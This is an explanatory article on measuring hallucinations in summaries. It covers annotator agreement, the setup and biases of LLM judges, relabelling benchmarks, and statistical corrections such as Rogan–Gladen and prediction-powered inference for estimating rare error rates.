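Raters who often disagree about individual summaries can still produce a reliable comparison of systems, because some of the disagreement averages out over many summaries. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) therefore measures reliability in two ways. Krippendorff's alpha shows how well raters agree on individual summaries, and split-half reliability checks whether two independent groups of ratings give the systems similar scores. A team choosing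 between two products mainly needs split-half reliability, while someone testing an error detector needs Krippendorff's alpha, because the detector has to match the label on each summary.

### Near-perfect agreement on novels

*LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in summaries of Chinese and English fiction, reports much higher agreement. The source texts run from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, which ought to make errors harder to check than in a short chat. Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries. Their kappa was 0.902 on whether a summary contained a hallucination, and it was high for each type of error too:

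| Type of error | Summaries with it | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong person, place or organisation | 44 | 0.954 |
| Wrong number | 22 | 1.000 |
| Wrong relationship | 14 | 1.000 |
| Event that contradicts the text | 48 | 0.914 |
| Invented event | 37 | 1.000 |
| Wrong cause | 23 | 1.000 |
| Reversed meaning | 16 | 0.875 |
| Wrong order of events | 34 | 0.820 |

The first type includes wrong pronouns and reversed roles, such as swapping the person who did something with the person it was done to. This makes it the closest type to misattribution and wrong gender, but the 0.954 is a single figure that also covers wrong names and places.

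By comparison, when Zhu and colleagues' annotators classified errors in summaries of chats and meetings, their kappa was only 0.25 to 0.44. The difference could come from the annotators, the instructions, the task or the choice of examples.

The task is probably a major reason. The LongNovel annotators saw each faulty summary paired with a sound one, and could compare both with the source. One planted error in a summary of *Sense and Sensibility* changes Edward Ferrars, whom Elinor loves, to his brother Robert. Seeing both versions shows an annotator exactly where to look, while someone who reads only the faulty one has to remember or look up which brother it was.

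Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell two kinds of item apart, gives a rough estimate of how much showing summaries in pairs helps. Suppose half of the summaries are faulty, and an annotator judges 84% of them correctly when shown one at a time. Under this theory, the same annotator would pick out the faulty summary in 92% of pairs. If two such annotators make independent mistakes, their kappa would rise from about 0.47 to 0.71, even though neither understands the text any better.

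Pairing also keeps the numbers of faulty and sound summaries equal, which avoids the low kappa that rare errors can cause. With equal numbers, a kappa of 0.902 means that the annotators disagreed on about ten of the 204 summaries, or about five pairs if they always marked one summary in each pair as faulty.

The errors may also have been unusually clear. Of the 300 faulty summaries in the full test set, language models created 156 by rewriting human-written summaries to include particular types of error. The other 144 contain mistakes that models made on their own. A planted error has a definite type and place, while a natural one may be a vague phrase that could count as two types or as no error. The benchmark also scores summaries from 0 to 5 and counts only scores of 0 to 2 as hallucinated. A summary with a trivial flaw can still count as sound under this rule, whereas in TRUE a score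 of 4 from one expert is enough to fail a summary.

Pairing also helped remove difficult cases, which the LongNovel paper describes as ambiguous or overly subjective. That is useful in a benchmark, because a detector shouldn't lose points for an answer that people can't agree on. But it means the kappa doesn't measure how well people would agree on every summary a product generates.

### Training, instructions and discussion

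Training may have contributed to the agreement on LongNovel. Its two annotators were researchers in natural language processing who worked from written guidelines with no time limit. They also had to identify the faulty sentence and explain what was wrong with it, which made it harder to flag a summary on a vague impression. But the SummEval experts' alpha of 0.41 in their first round suggests that training in the field does not ensure high agreement by itself.

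Raters can agree closely without comparing pairs when the instructions are clear and the answer can be checked. In Sitaram and colleagues' study, native speakers reached a kappa of 0.82 on gender assumptions in complete meeting summaries. The question was narrow, and the transcripts were short enough to check. Gender assumptions were also common in those summaries, so rarity did not lower kappa.

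*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for summaries of product reviews. Faithfulness was among the qualities raters agreed on most, which the paper attributes to product information that they could check. Overall alpha rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.86 in the second. Agreement on relevance also improved, which the paper attributes to more comprehensive guidelines on what counts as important.

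Discussion between raters also raises agreement, but it can make the agreement figure meaningless. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters with experience in summarising opinions scored summaries from 1 to 5. Whenever two of them differed by two points or more, they discussed the summary until all three scores were within one point of each other, which guaranteed close agreement in the final scores.

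When errors are rare, discussing a few summaries can raise kappa considerably. In the earlier example, the two annotators flagged five summaries each but shared only two of those flags, which gave a kappa of 0.37. Suppose they discuss four of the six summaries on which they disagreed, and decide that two are faulty and two are sound. They now share four flags and disagree on two summaries, so kappa rises to 0.79.

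The new labels may well be better, since one annotator can point out a line the other missed, such as the one in which Robin asks about the brace. But the 0.79 no longer estimates how often two people would agree working separately. Researchers should therefore calculate kappa before any discussion and use the corrected labels afterwards. The LongNovel annotators also resolved their disagreements by discussion, but their reported figures probably come from before it, since full consensus would have made every kappa 1.

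*OpinSummEval* (2023) describes a stricter procedure. Between rounds, raters could discuss problems with the guidelines but not the score for a particular summary, because that could create false agreement. If kappa for a batch was below 0.61, they annotated it again in the next round. Repeating only the batches with low agreement can still inflate the final kappa, because some will improve by luck and nobody rechecks those that scored well by luck the first time.

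Excluding raters has a similar effect. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd workers first completed a qualification round on 20 source documents, each with six summaries that experts had already rated. The researchers then calculated alpha after every 20 items and sent reminders of the instructions if it fell below 0.70. They excluded anyone whose ratings correlated below 0.60 with the other raters' ratings, and calculated the published agreement from the remaining ratings. This is a sensible way to remove careless raters, but it can also remove a careful one, such as the only rater who checks every pronoun against the transcript.

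## Can a language model stand in for the human annotator?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to find or score errors in a summary. Several of the figures in earlier sections came from LLM judges, and a judge's results depend a good deal on how researchers set it up.

### Setting up a judge

A typical prompt contains a definition of the error, the source, the summary and a format for the answer. For Robin's visit, the judge might receive the transcript and the five-sentence summary, with an instruction to quote anything the transcript doesn't support and explain why. A program then turns the answer into a label.

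The rule for doubtful cases can change the verdict, as can the definition. *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check summaries of chats and news articles. Under its prompt, the judge must split a summary into claims, look for evidence on each one, and answer "Not Hallucination" if it is unsure. The prompt that Atasoy and colleagues used on SummEval and QAGS has no such rule, so the same model would probably flag more summaries with their prompt.

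Researchers can ask the model about each kind of error separately or about all of them together. One general question about Robin's summary would only return "hallucinated", which doesn't distinguish the invented fall from the swapped speaker or the two wrong pronouns. Atasoy and colleagues asked only for the first unsupported passage the model could find. That is enough to label a whole summary, but on Robin's the model could stop at "since a fall" without reporting the other errors. Separate questions also let researchers check each kind of error against a different source, such as a staff profile for pronouns.

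If a judge has to quote the passage it objects to, a program can check that the quoted words appear in the text. Asking for evidence before the verdict can also change the verdict, because each part of a language model's answer depends on the parts it has already written. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small open-weight models. The models compared pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other, so the right answer was usually a tie.

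| Prompt | Share of equivalent pairs called a tie |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the better summary and explain briefly | About 0% |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first | 71% to 84% |
| Write notes with quotations, then score from the notes alone | 82% to 94% |

Most of the improvement came from naming the criteria. These pairs had no real differences, so the test doesn't show that quotations help a judge find a real error.

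A judge may also give different answers to the same request. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated requests to a range of judges. GPT-5.4 changed 5 of 96 verdicts, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol changed none. GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, also changed none, but it changed 2 of 48 when the researchers reworded the instructions. A judge that answers one prompt consistently may therefore still give different verdicts when the prompt is reworded.

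Running a model judge several times can average out random variation, but it won't help if the judge misses a swapped speaker every time. The rule for combining the verdicts also affects the result, as it does with several human raters.

### Newer judges on summaries

Li and colleagues also tested three judges on 400 summaries from HaluEval, a collection of texts with and without hallucinations. Each of 200 documents came with its original summary, labelled sound, and a generated one, labelled hallucinated, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

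| Judge | Agreement with the labels on summaries | Accuracy on hard comparisons of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a label and probabilities | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.0% | 64.0% |

The last column comes from JudgeBench, where judges choose the correct one of two answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4.1 mini on JudgeBench but no better on summaries. One possible reason is that many of the summary labels are wrong, which would limit any judge's score. A label can be wrong because the original summary contains an unsupported detail or because an attempt to write a hallucinated summary failed.

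Li and colleagues rechecked some of the labels on HaluEval's mostly short answers to questions, but nobody rechecked the labels on the summaries. One member of the team reviewed the disputed answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Of 26 answers on which both JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, 24 had labels that the evidence did not support. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a set of 240 answers from 86.7% to 98.3%. That figure does not reliably indicate its accuracy on summaries, because the researchers did not run it on them and a long summary is harder to check than a short answer.

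Wrong labels can't explain every problem, because two recent judges can disagree about the same summaries. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 1,000 Bangla summaries written by a small model. GPT-5.2 flagged none of them, while Claude flagged 25.5%. GPT-5.2's average faithfulness score was 9.64 out of 10, so it rated some summaries below perfect but evidently treated no fault as serious enough to flag.

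Five of the paper's authors then checked 200 of the summaries without knowing the judges' verdicts. Claude's hallucination labels matched theirs in 82% of cases, and GPT-5.2's in 41%. Half of the sample came from cases where the judges had disagreed, so neither figure measures accuracy on ordinary summaries. However, using GPT-5.2 as the only judge would have given a hallucination rate of zero.

### When the models and the label disagree

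Atasoy and colleagues studied how often a benchmark's label is wrong when a model contradicts it. They used 1,600 summaries from SummEval and 235 from QAGS, with the yes-or-no labels that TRUE had derived from human ratings. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Each model gave a reason and either quoted an unsupported passage, which counted as a flag, or wrote "none".

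Both models agreed with the original label on about 83% of the QAGS summaries and 85% of the SummEval ones, leaving 41 conflicts in QAGS and 242 in SummEval. Two authors reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. They worked separately at first, and could see the original label and both models' reasons and quotations. They agreed on 36 of the 41 and 83 of the 100, then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, they took the majority of their own two labels, the two models' labels and the original.

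Where both models opposed the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS cases (71%) and 55 of 63 SummEval cases (87%). The results look different when split by what the models had said. This table combines the two benchmarks and shows how often the reviewers sided against the original label:

| Who opposed the label | Model flagged, label passed | Model passed, label flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
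| Both models | 43 of 44 | 27 of 40 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 3 of 3 | 1 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 26 of 31 | 0 of 4 |
| Total | 72 of 78 (92%) | 28 of 63 (44%) |

The reviewers accepted nearly all of the models' flags but fewer than half of their passes. The original annotators may have missed real errors, which are easy to see once quoted. But each flag also came with an argument against a particular passage, and reading it may have made the reviewers more likely to find fault. The study can't separate these explanations because the reviewers always saw the models' reasons when they judged a summary.

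The tie-break also favoured the models. If both models disagreed with the original label and the two reviewers could not agree, the models' answer won by three votes to two, because the original label counted as only one vote and the reviewers were split. The paper doesn't report how many cases ended this way, but there were at most 5 in QAGS and 17 in SummEval, the numbers on which the reviewers first disagreed.

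After the review, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Some of this gain was almost guaranteed. Changing a label that differed from both models' answers raises the accuracy of both, while changing one that differed from only one model's answer raises that model's accuracy and lowers the other's by the same amount. So the average accuracy of the two models could not fall.

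The models' scores on QAGS could have fallen if the reviewers had also checked the 194 summaries on which the models and the label agreed. Each wrong label among these would count against both models. If 15 of them were wrong, or about 8%, the average gain on QAGS would disappear. Nobody rechecked the 1,358 cases of agreement in SummEval either. The SummEval figures also assume that the 142 unreviewed conflicts would have turned out like the first 100.

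The study is good evidence that these benchmarks contain wrong labels, especially since Li and colleagues' reviewer found many in HaluEval without seeing any verdicts. It doesn't show that the models are more accurate than human annotators. A fairer test would use reviewers with no stake in the result, hide the labels and the models' reasons from them at first, and include a random sample of the cases where everyone agreed.

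### Judge–human agreement as a share of human agreement

Another way to test a judge is to compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Subbalakshmi and colleagues had two graduate students with expertise in hallucination label some of the outputs from each of their tasks, which included answering questions as well as summarising. They then calculated this ratio:

ratio = kappa between judge and humans / kappa between the two humans

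The ratio averaged 84%, and the researchers concluded that the judge was a reliable proxy for human judgement. Dividing by human agreement allows for the difficulty of the task, since a judge can't closely match two people who often disagree with each other. But the paper doesn't report the number of outputs labelled or either kappa, and the ratio could be 84% whether the judge's agreement with humans was high or low.

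To see why, suppose half of the items are faulty, each labeller is equally accurate on faulty and sound items, and their mistakes are independent. The kappa between two labellers with accuracies a and b is then (2a − 1)(2b − 1). If both humans have accuracy h and the judge has accuracy j, the ratio simplifies to (2j − 1) / (2h − 1). It compares how far the judge and a human each exceed guessing. Here are four cases in which the ratio is 84%:

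| Kappa between humans | Kappa between judge and humans | Human accuracy | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 89% | 83% |
| 0.40 | 0.34 | 82% | 77% |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 72% | 69% |

In the last case the judge gets nearly a third of the items wrong, and its ratio looks good only because the humans are not much better.

Low human agreement also makes the ratio unstable. In the same case, if the kappa between the humans had been 0.25 instead of 0.20, the ratio would be 67%. At 0.15 it would be 112%, and the judge would appear to outperform the humans. With a small sample, kappa can easily vary that much by chance.

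The assumption that people and the judge make mistakes independently may also be too optimistic. If they tend to overlook the same swapped speakers, they will agree on those summaries and all be wrong.

An average over several tasks can hide a failure on one of them. In Sitaram and colleagues' study of gender errors, the same calculation would give GPT-4o a ratio of about 51% for assumptions and 18% for mistakes. Researchers should therefore report both kappas for each type of error, with the number of items and how many were faulty.

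### A preference for the judge's own family

Several companies use one family of models both to write summaries and to judge them. If a judge gives its own family high scores, it may be biased, or that family may write better summaries. To distinguish bias from better writing, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgements of the same answers.

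*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor their own family's answers by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. Judges from four families of older open-weight models chose between pairs of chat answers. Each family's answers got more support from their own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A simpler comparison, of how much support one judge gave to different families, was misleading because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. It made the Qwen judge look heavily biased, with a 16-point preference for its own family's answers, and the Yi judge look unbiased.

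Familiar wording may partly explain the family effect. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability to each piece of text from its own model family as to text from other families. Allowing for this in the analysis reduced the effect by 61%. This is a statistical association, because the researchers did not test whether making a text more predictable would raise its score.

Asking narrow yes-or-no questions doesn't remove a model's bias toward its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a particular test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if the code was its own than if it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was still right 97% of the time overall. A judge can be very accurate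 and still make its few mistakes mostly in its own favour, which matters when ranking models.

Two of their findings bear on how to ask about errors in summaries:

- In a test on medical advice, criteria that describe a fault were more open to the bias than criteria that describe a merit. "Does the summary contain an unsupported claim?" describes a fault.
- Judges favoured themselves slightly more when they considered one criterion at a time than when they considered all of them together. A separate question for each error therefore has a possible cost.

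A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A panel isn't necessarily more accurate than its best member. Tamber and colleagues found that adding other models to OpenAI's o3-mini-high didn't improve FaithJudge's results on summaries, and that o3-mini-high tended to report too few hallucinations.

The bias also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. The paper found no sign that Llama or Mistral models favoured output from their own model family. The tests by Awuni, Pombal and their colleagues didn't use summaries, so the size of the effect for summaries is uncertain.

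A common precaution is to choose a judge that wrote none of the summaries. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) gives this as one reason for choosing GPT-5. However, GPT-5-mini wrote the summaries that human readers saw in the same study, and GPT-5 could favor a related model's summaries wherever it scores them. The study also reports results from a second judge, Google's MedGemma, which is a useful check.

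### Order and authorship

When a language model judges two texts, its choice may depend on which comes first. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain a rate that high. If a judge ignored order and picked a given text with probability p each time, its choices in two runs would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The Gemma judge changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs, so position must often have determined its choice.

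Newer judges do much better. Li and colleagues reversed the order of 1,850 pairs of answers, and these are the shares of verdicts that changed:

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5% | 0.9% |

This problem can affect tests that show the judge two versions together, such as the one in which GPT-4o chose the summary that handled gender better. It doesn't arise when a judge checks one summary at a time against its source. Researchers can run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, although this discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

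Being told who wrote a summary can also influence a judge. Tapwal and colleagues showed judges two equivalent summaries, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program. The labels were wrong at first, and the researchers then corrected them. With the simplest prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% when they had to write notes with quotations first. Part of that improvement may have come about because the judges called most pairs a tie when they wrote notes, which left no winner to change.

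The judges' explanations changed considerably with the labels even when their verdicts stayed the same, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how a judge reached its verdict. A reviewer still has to check the quoted passage against the source. All five judges were small models, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones, but leaving the names of the systems out of the prompt has no downside.

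## Why are rare errors hard to count, and how can a count be corrected?

When most summaries are correct, an imperfect judge has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries (5%) have a swapped speaker, and the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 72%. Its balanced accuracy is 71%, about what GPT-5 achieved on swapped speakers in the summaries that Ramnath and colleagues collected.

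| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags | 35 | 266 | 301 |
| Judge passes | 15 | 684 | 699 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 30% of the summaries, six times the true rate, and about seven of every eight flags are false. The flagged rate also changes little when the true rate changes. It would be 28% if no summary had a swapped speaker and 32% if a tenth of them did, so if a team halved its errors from 10% to 5%, the flagged rate would fall by only two points.

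Specificity, the share of error-free items that a checker correctly leaves unflagged, matters more when errors are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If that share is 0.1% and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

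### Working back to the true rate

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra gives the true rate. Flags come from faulty summaries that the judge catches and from sound ones that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

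Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.301 + 0.72 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.72 − 1), which is 0.021 / 0.42, or 5%.

Corrections of this kind can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), language models flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 police incident logs. Adjusting for the mistakes that human reviewers found in a sample lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

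The weakness of the formula is the subtraction on top. Nearly all of the 30.1% flagged rate is false alarms, and only 2.1 points remain after removing them. A small mistake about specificity can therefore change the answer completely:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- |
| 69% | −2.3% |
| 70% | 0.3% |
| 72% (correct) | 5.0% |
| 74% | 9.3% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Assuming a sensitivity of 60% instead of 70% changes the corrected rate to 6.6%, and assuming 80% changes it to 4.0%. To estimate this judge's specificity to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 1,900 sound summaries.

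Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) write in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the estimator often produces negative rates and wrongly treats the accuracy of the test as known exactly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, replaces negative results with zero. That is reasonable, but a zero obtained this way means only that the judge raised no more flags than its false alarms would explain, and isn't evidence that there were no errors.

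Corrected estimates also become unstable as the bottom of the fraction shrinks, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The bottom is zero for a judge that flags faulty and sound summaries equally often. In the example it is 0.42, and dividing by it more than doubles any error in the top.

No formula can correct the count from a judge that never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The check relied only on crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the language model's quality scores. When the flagged rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the judge's sensitivity. The same applies to the 1,000 Bangla summaries, none of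 which GPT-5.2 flagged.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against mixing units. They measured sensitivity per recurring type of defect but the flagged rate per conversation, so they present their corrected figures only as rough illustrations. Likewise, a judge's sensitivity to swapped speakers, if measured per sentence, can't be used to correct a rate measured per summary.

### Adding a small human-labelled sample

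Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample, the judge labels the same sample and a much larger set, and the difference on the sample corrects the judge's rate on the large set:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 30.1% of 10,000 summaries. In a separate random sample of 400, it flags 120 (30%), while people find 20 faulty (5%). The judge overcounts by 25 percentage points in that sample, and subtracting this from 30.1% gives a corrected rate of 5.1%.

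The confidence interval has to allow for chance in both the large set and the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the variance of the estimate by adding the variance of the judge's labels, divided by the size of the large set, to the variance of the difference between the human and judge labels, divided by the size of the sample. The square root of that sum is the standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here the interval is 5.1% plus or minus 4.7 percentage points.

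This is worse than ignoring the judge. The 400 human labels by themselves give 5% plus or minus 2.1 points, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than its 10,000 labels remove. A refined version, PPI++, deals with this by giving the judge a weight:

corrected rate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. PPI++ picks the weight with the smallest variance, which for this judge is only about 0.09. Here are the approximate margins for the same 400 human and 10,000 machine labels, with a true rate of 5%:

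| Method | Judge with 70% sensitivity, 72% specificity | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.7 points | ±1.4 points |
| PPI | ±4.7 points | ±1.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 points | ±1.2 points |

Adding 10,000 machine labels from the weaker judge is worth about as much as adding 16 human labels, while the same number from the better judge is worth more than 900.

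Results on real data are similar. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with human labels for a tenth of the cases. The intervals from PPI++ were roughly a third as wide as those from Rogan–Gladen.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when a judge's estimate, corrected by the Rogan–Gladen method, is more precise than one from human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on similar chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on faulty and sound items must be about 85% accurate to beat human labels alone if half the items are faulty, but about 96% accurate if only 5% are.

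They nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works if the labelled set has a different share of faulty items from the large set. Annotators could therefore label a set with extra speaker swaps planted in it, which would make PPI's answer wrong. But the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. If researchers measured a sensitivity of 98% on planted swaps when the sensitivity on natural swaps was 70%, the corrected rate in the example would be 3% instead of 5%.

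A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's output it is checking. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Mistral Large's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 when it judged answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one correction for both models could make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. A comparison of two summarisers therefore needs human labels for a sample from each.

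Researchers should also choose at random which summaries to label. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies prediction-powered inference (PPI) to AI evaluation assumes that researchers choose what to label without regard to the results so far. Labelling more summaries until the error rate looks right would break that assumption.

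### Finding no errors

The true error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the true rate is r, the probability of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit on r is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Ramnath and colleagues found no assumptions about a speaker's identity in 192 summaries, so the upper limit on the rate is 3/192, or about 1.6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would have required 3,000 summaries with no such assumptions.

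The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. The speakers were called "Human" and "Assistant". If none of them had a name or gender to get wrong, the 1.6% can't be used to estimate how often the same model would call Robin "he". For that estimate, n is the number of summaries about people whose gender the model could get wrong, which may be zero.

The cases must also be independent. If the 192 summaries had covered only 48 conversations, with four summaries of each, and an error in one summary always appeared in the other three, the limit would be 3/48, or 6.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers, instead of single pairs of items, to calculate confidence intervals.

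Missed errors also raise the upper limit on the error rate. If annotators notice only 80% of gender assumptions and find none in 192 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. If a judge with a known sensitivity of 20% flags nothing in 100 conversations, the limit would be 15%. No limit can be set if the judge's sensitivity is unknown.

### Choosing a denominator

Even with a perfect count of gender errors, the choice of denominator can decide which system looks better. For example, a company might change its meeting assistant to use "they" or a name more often, then test both versions on the same 200 meetings. The old version uses 240 gendered words across 80 summaries, and 12 are errors, meaning mistakes or assumptions. The new version uses 40 gendered words across 20 summaries, and 4 are errors.

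| Denominator | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All summaries | 8 of 200 (4%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Summaries with a gendered word | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Gendered words | 12 of 240 (5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The new version halves the number of summaries with a gender error, which is what matters to the people in the meetings. But each gendered word it uses is twice as likely to be wrong, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to let it use more of them.

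### Sampling where errors are likely

When errors are rare, annotators who label a random sample spend most of their time on summaries that have none. Researchers can instead label more of the summaries that are likely to contain an error, then weight the results so that the oversampling doesn't inflate the estimated error rate.

Suppose a simple program sorts 10,000 summaries into 1,000 risky ones, which use a gendered word for someone whose gender it can't find in the transcript, and 9,000 others. Annotators check 200 from each group:

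| Group | Checked | Faulty | Summaries each one represents | Estimated faulty in group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 risky | 200 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| 9,000 others | 200 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

The estimate is 245 faulty summaries in 10,000, or 2.45%. Without the weights it would be 41 in 400, or 10%. A random sample of 400 would contain only about ten faulty summaries. Annotators would have to check about 850 randomly chosen summaries to match the precision of the weighted sample.

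The weights also carry a risk, because a single summary can shift the estimate. If annotators had found two faulty summaries among the 200 others instead of one, the estimate would have risen to 2.9%. Leaving that group out would be worse, because nobody would know what the program had missed.

Pinterest's system works the same way. Each item has its own chance of selection, which rises with its number of views and a risk score from another model and is never zero. The score affects which items the system checks, but not how it labels them. In production, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as when they sampled by views alone. In a simulation, moderate use of the risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Relying on the score too heavily made the interval nearly three times as wide as moderate use did, because a few low-scoring items then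 carried very large weights.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a related method to language models that almost never fail a test. The method learns which versions of a problem cause failures and samples those more often, to measure failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a rate is below that level would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

Screening can also limit false alarms. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) searched about five million police reports of car crashes in Texas for mentions of pregnancy, which appear in roughly one report in a thousand. A model with 99.9% specificity would have raised about 5,000 false alarms if run on every report, nearly as many as there were real cases. Rafe and Das first used a word search to pick out 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. They also ran the model on about 500,000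 of the remaining reports to estimate how many cases the search had missed. After correcting for the model's errors, which people measured on a sample, they estimated 5,467 cases, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.
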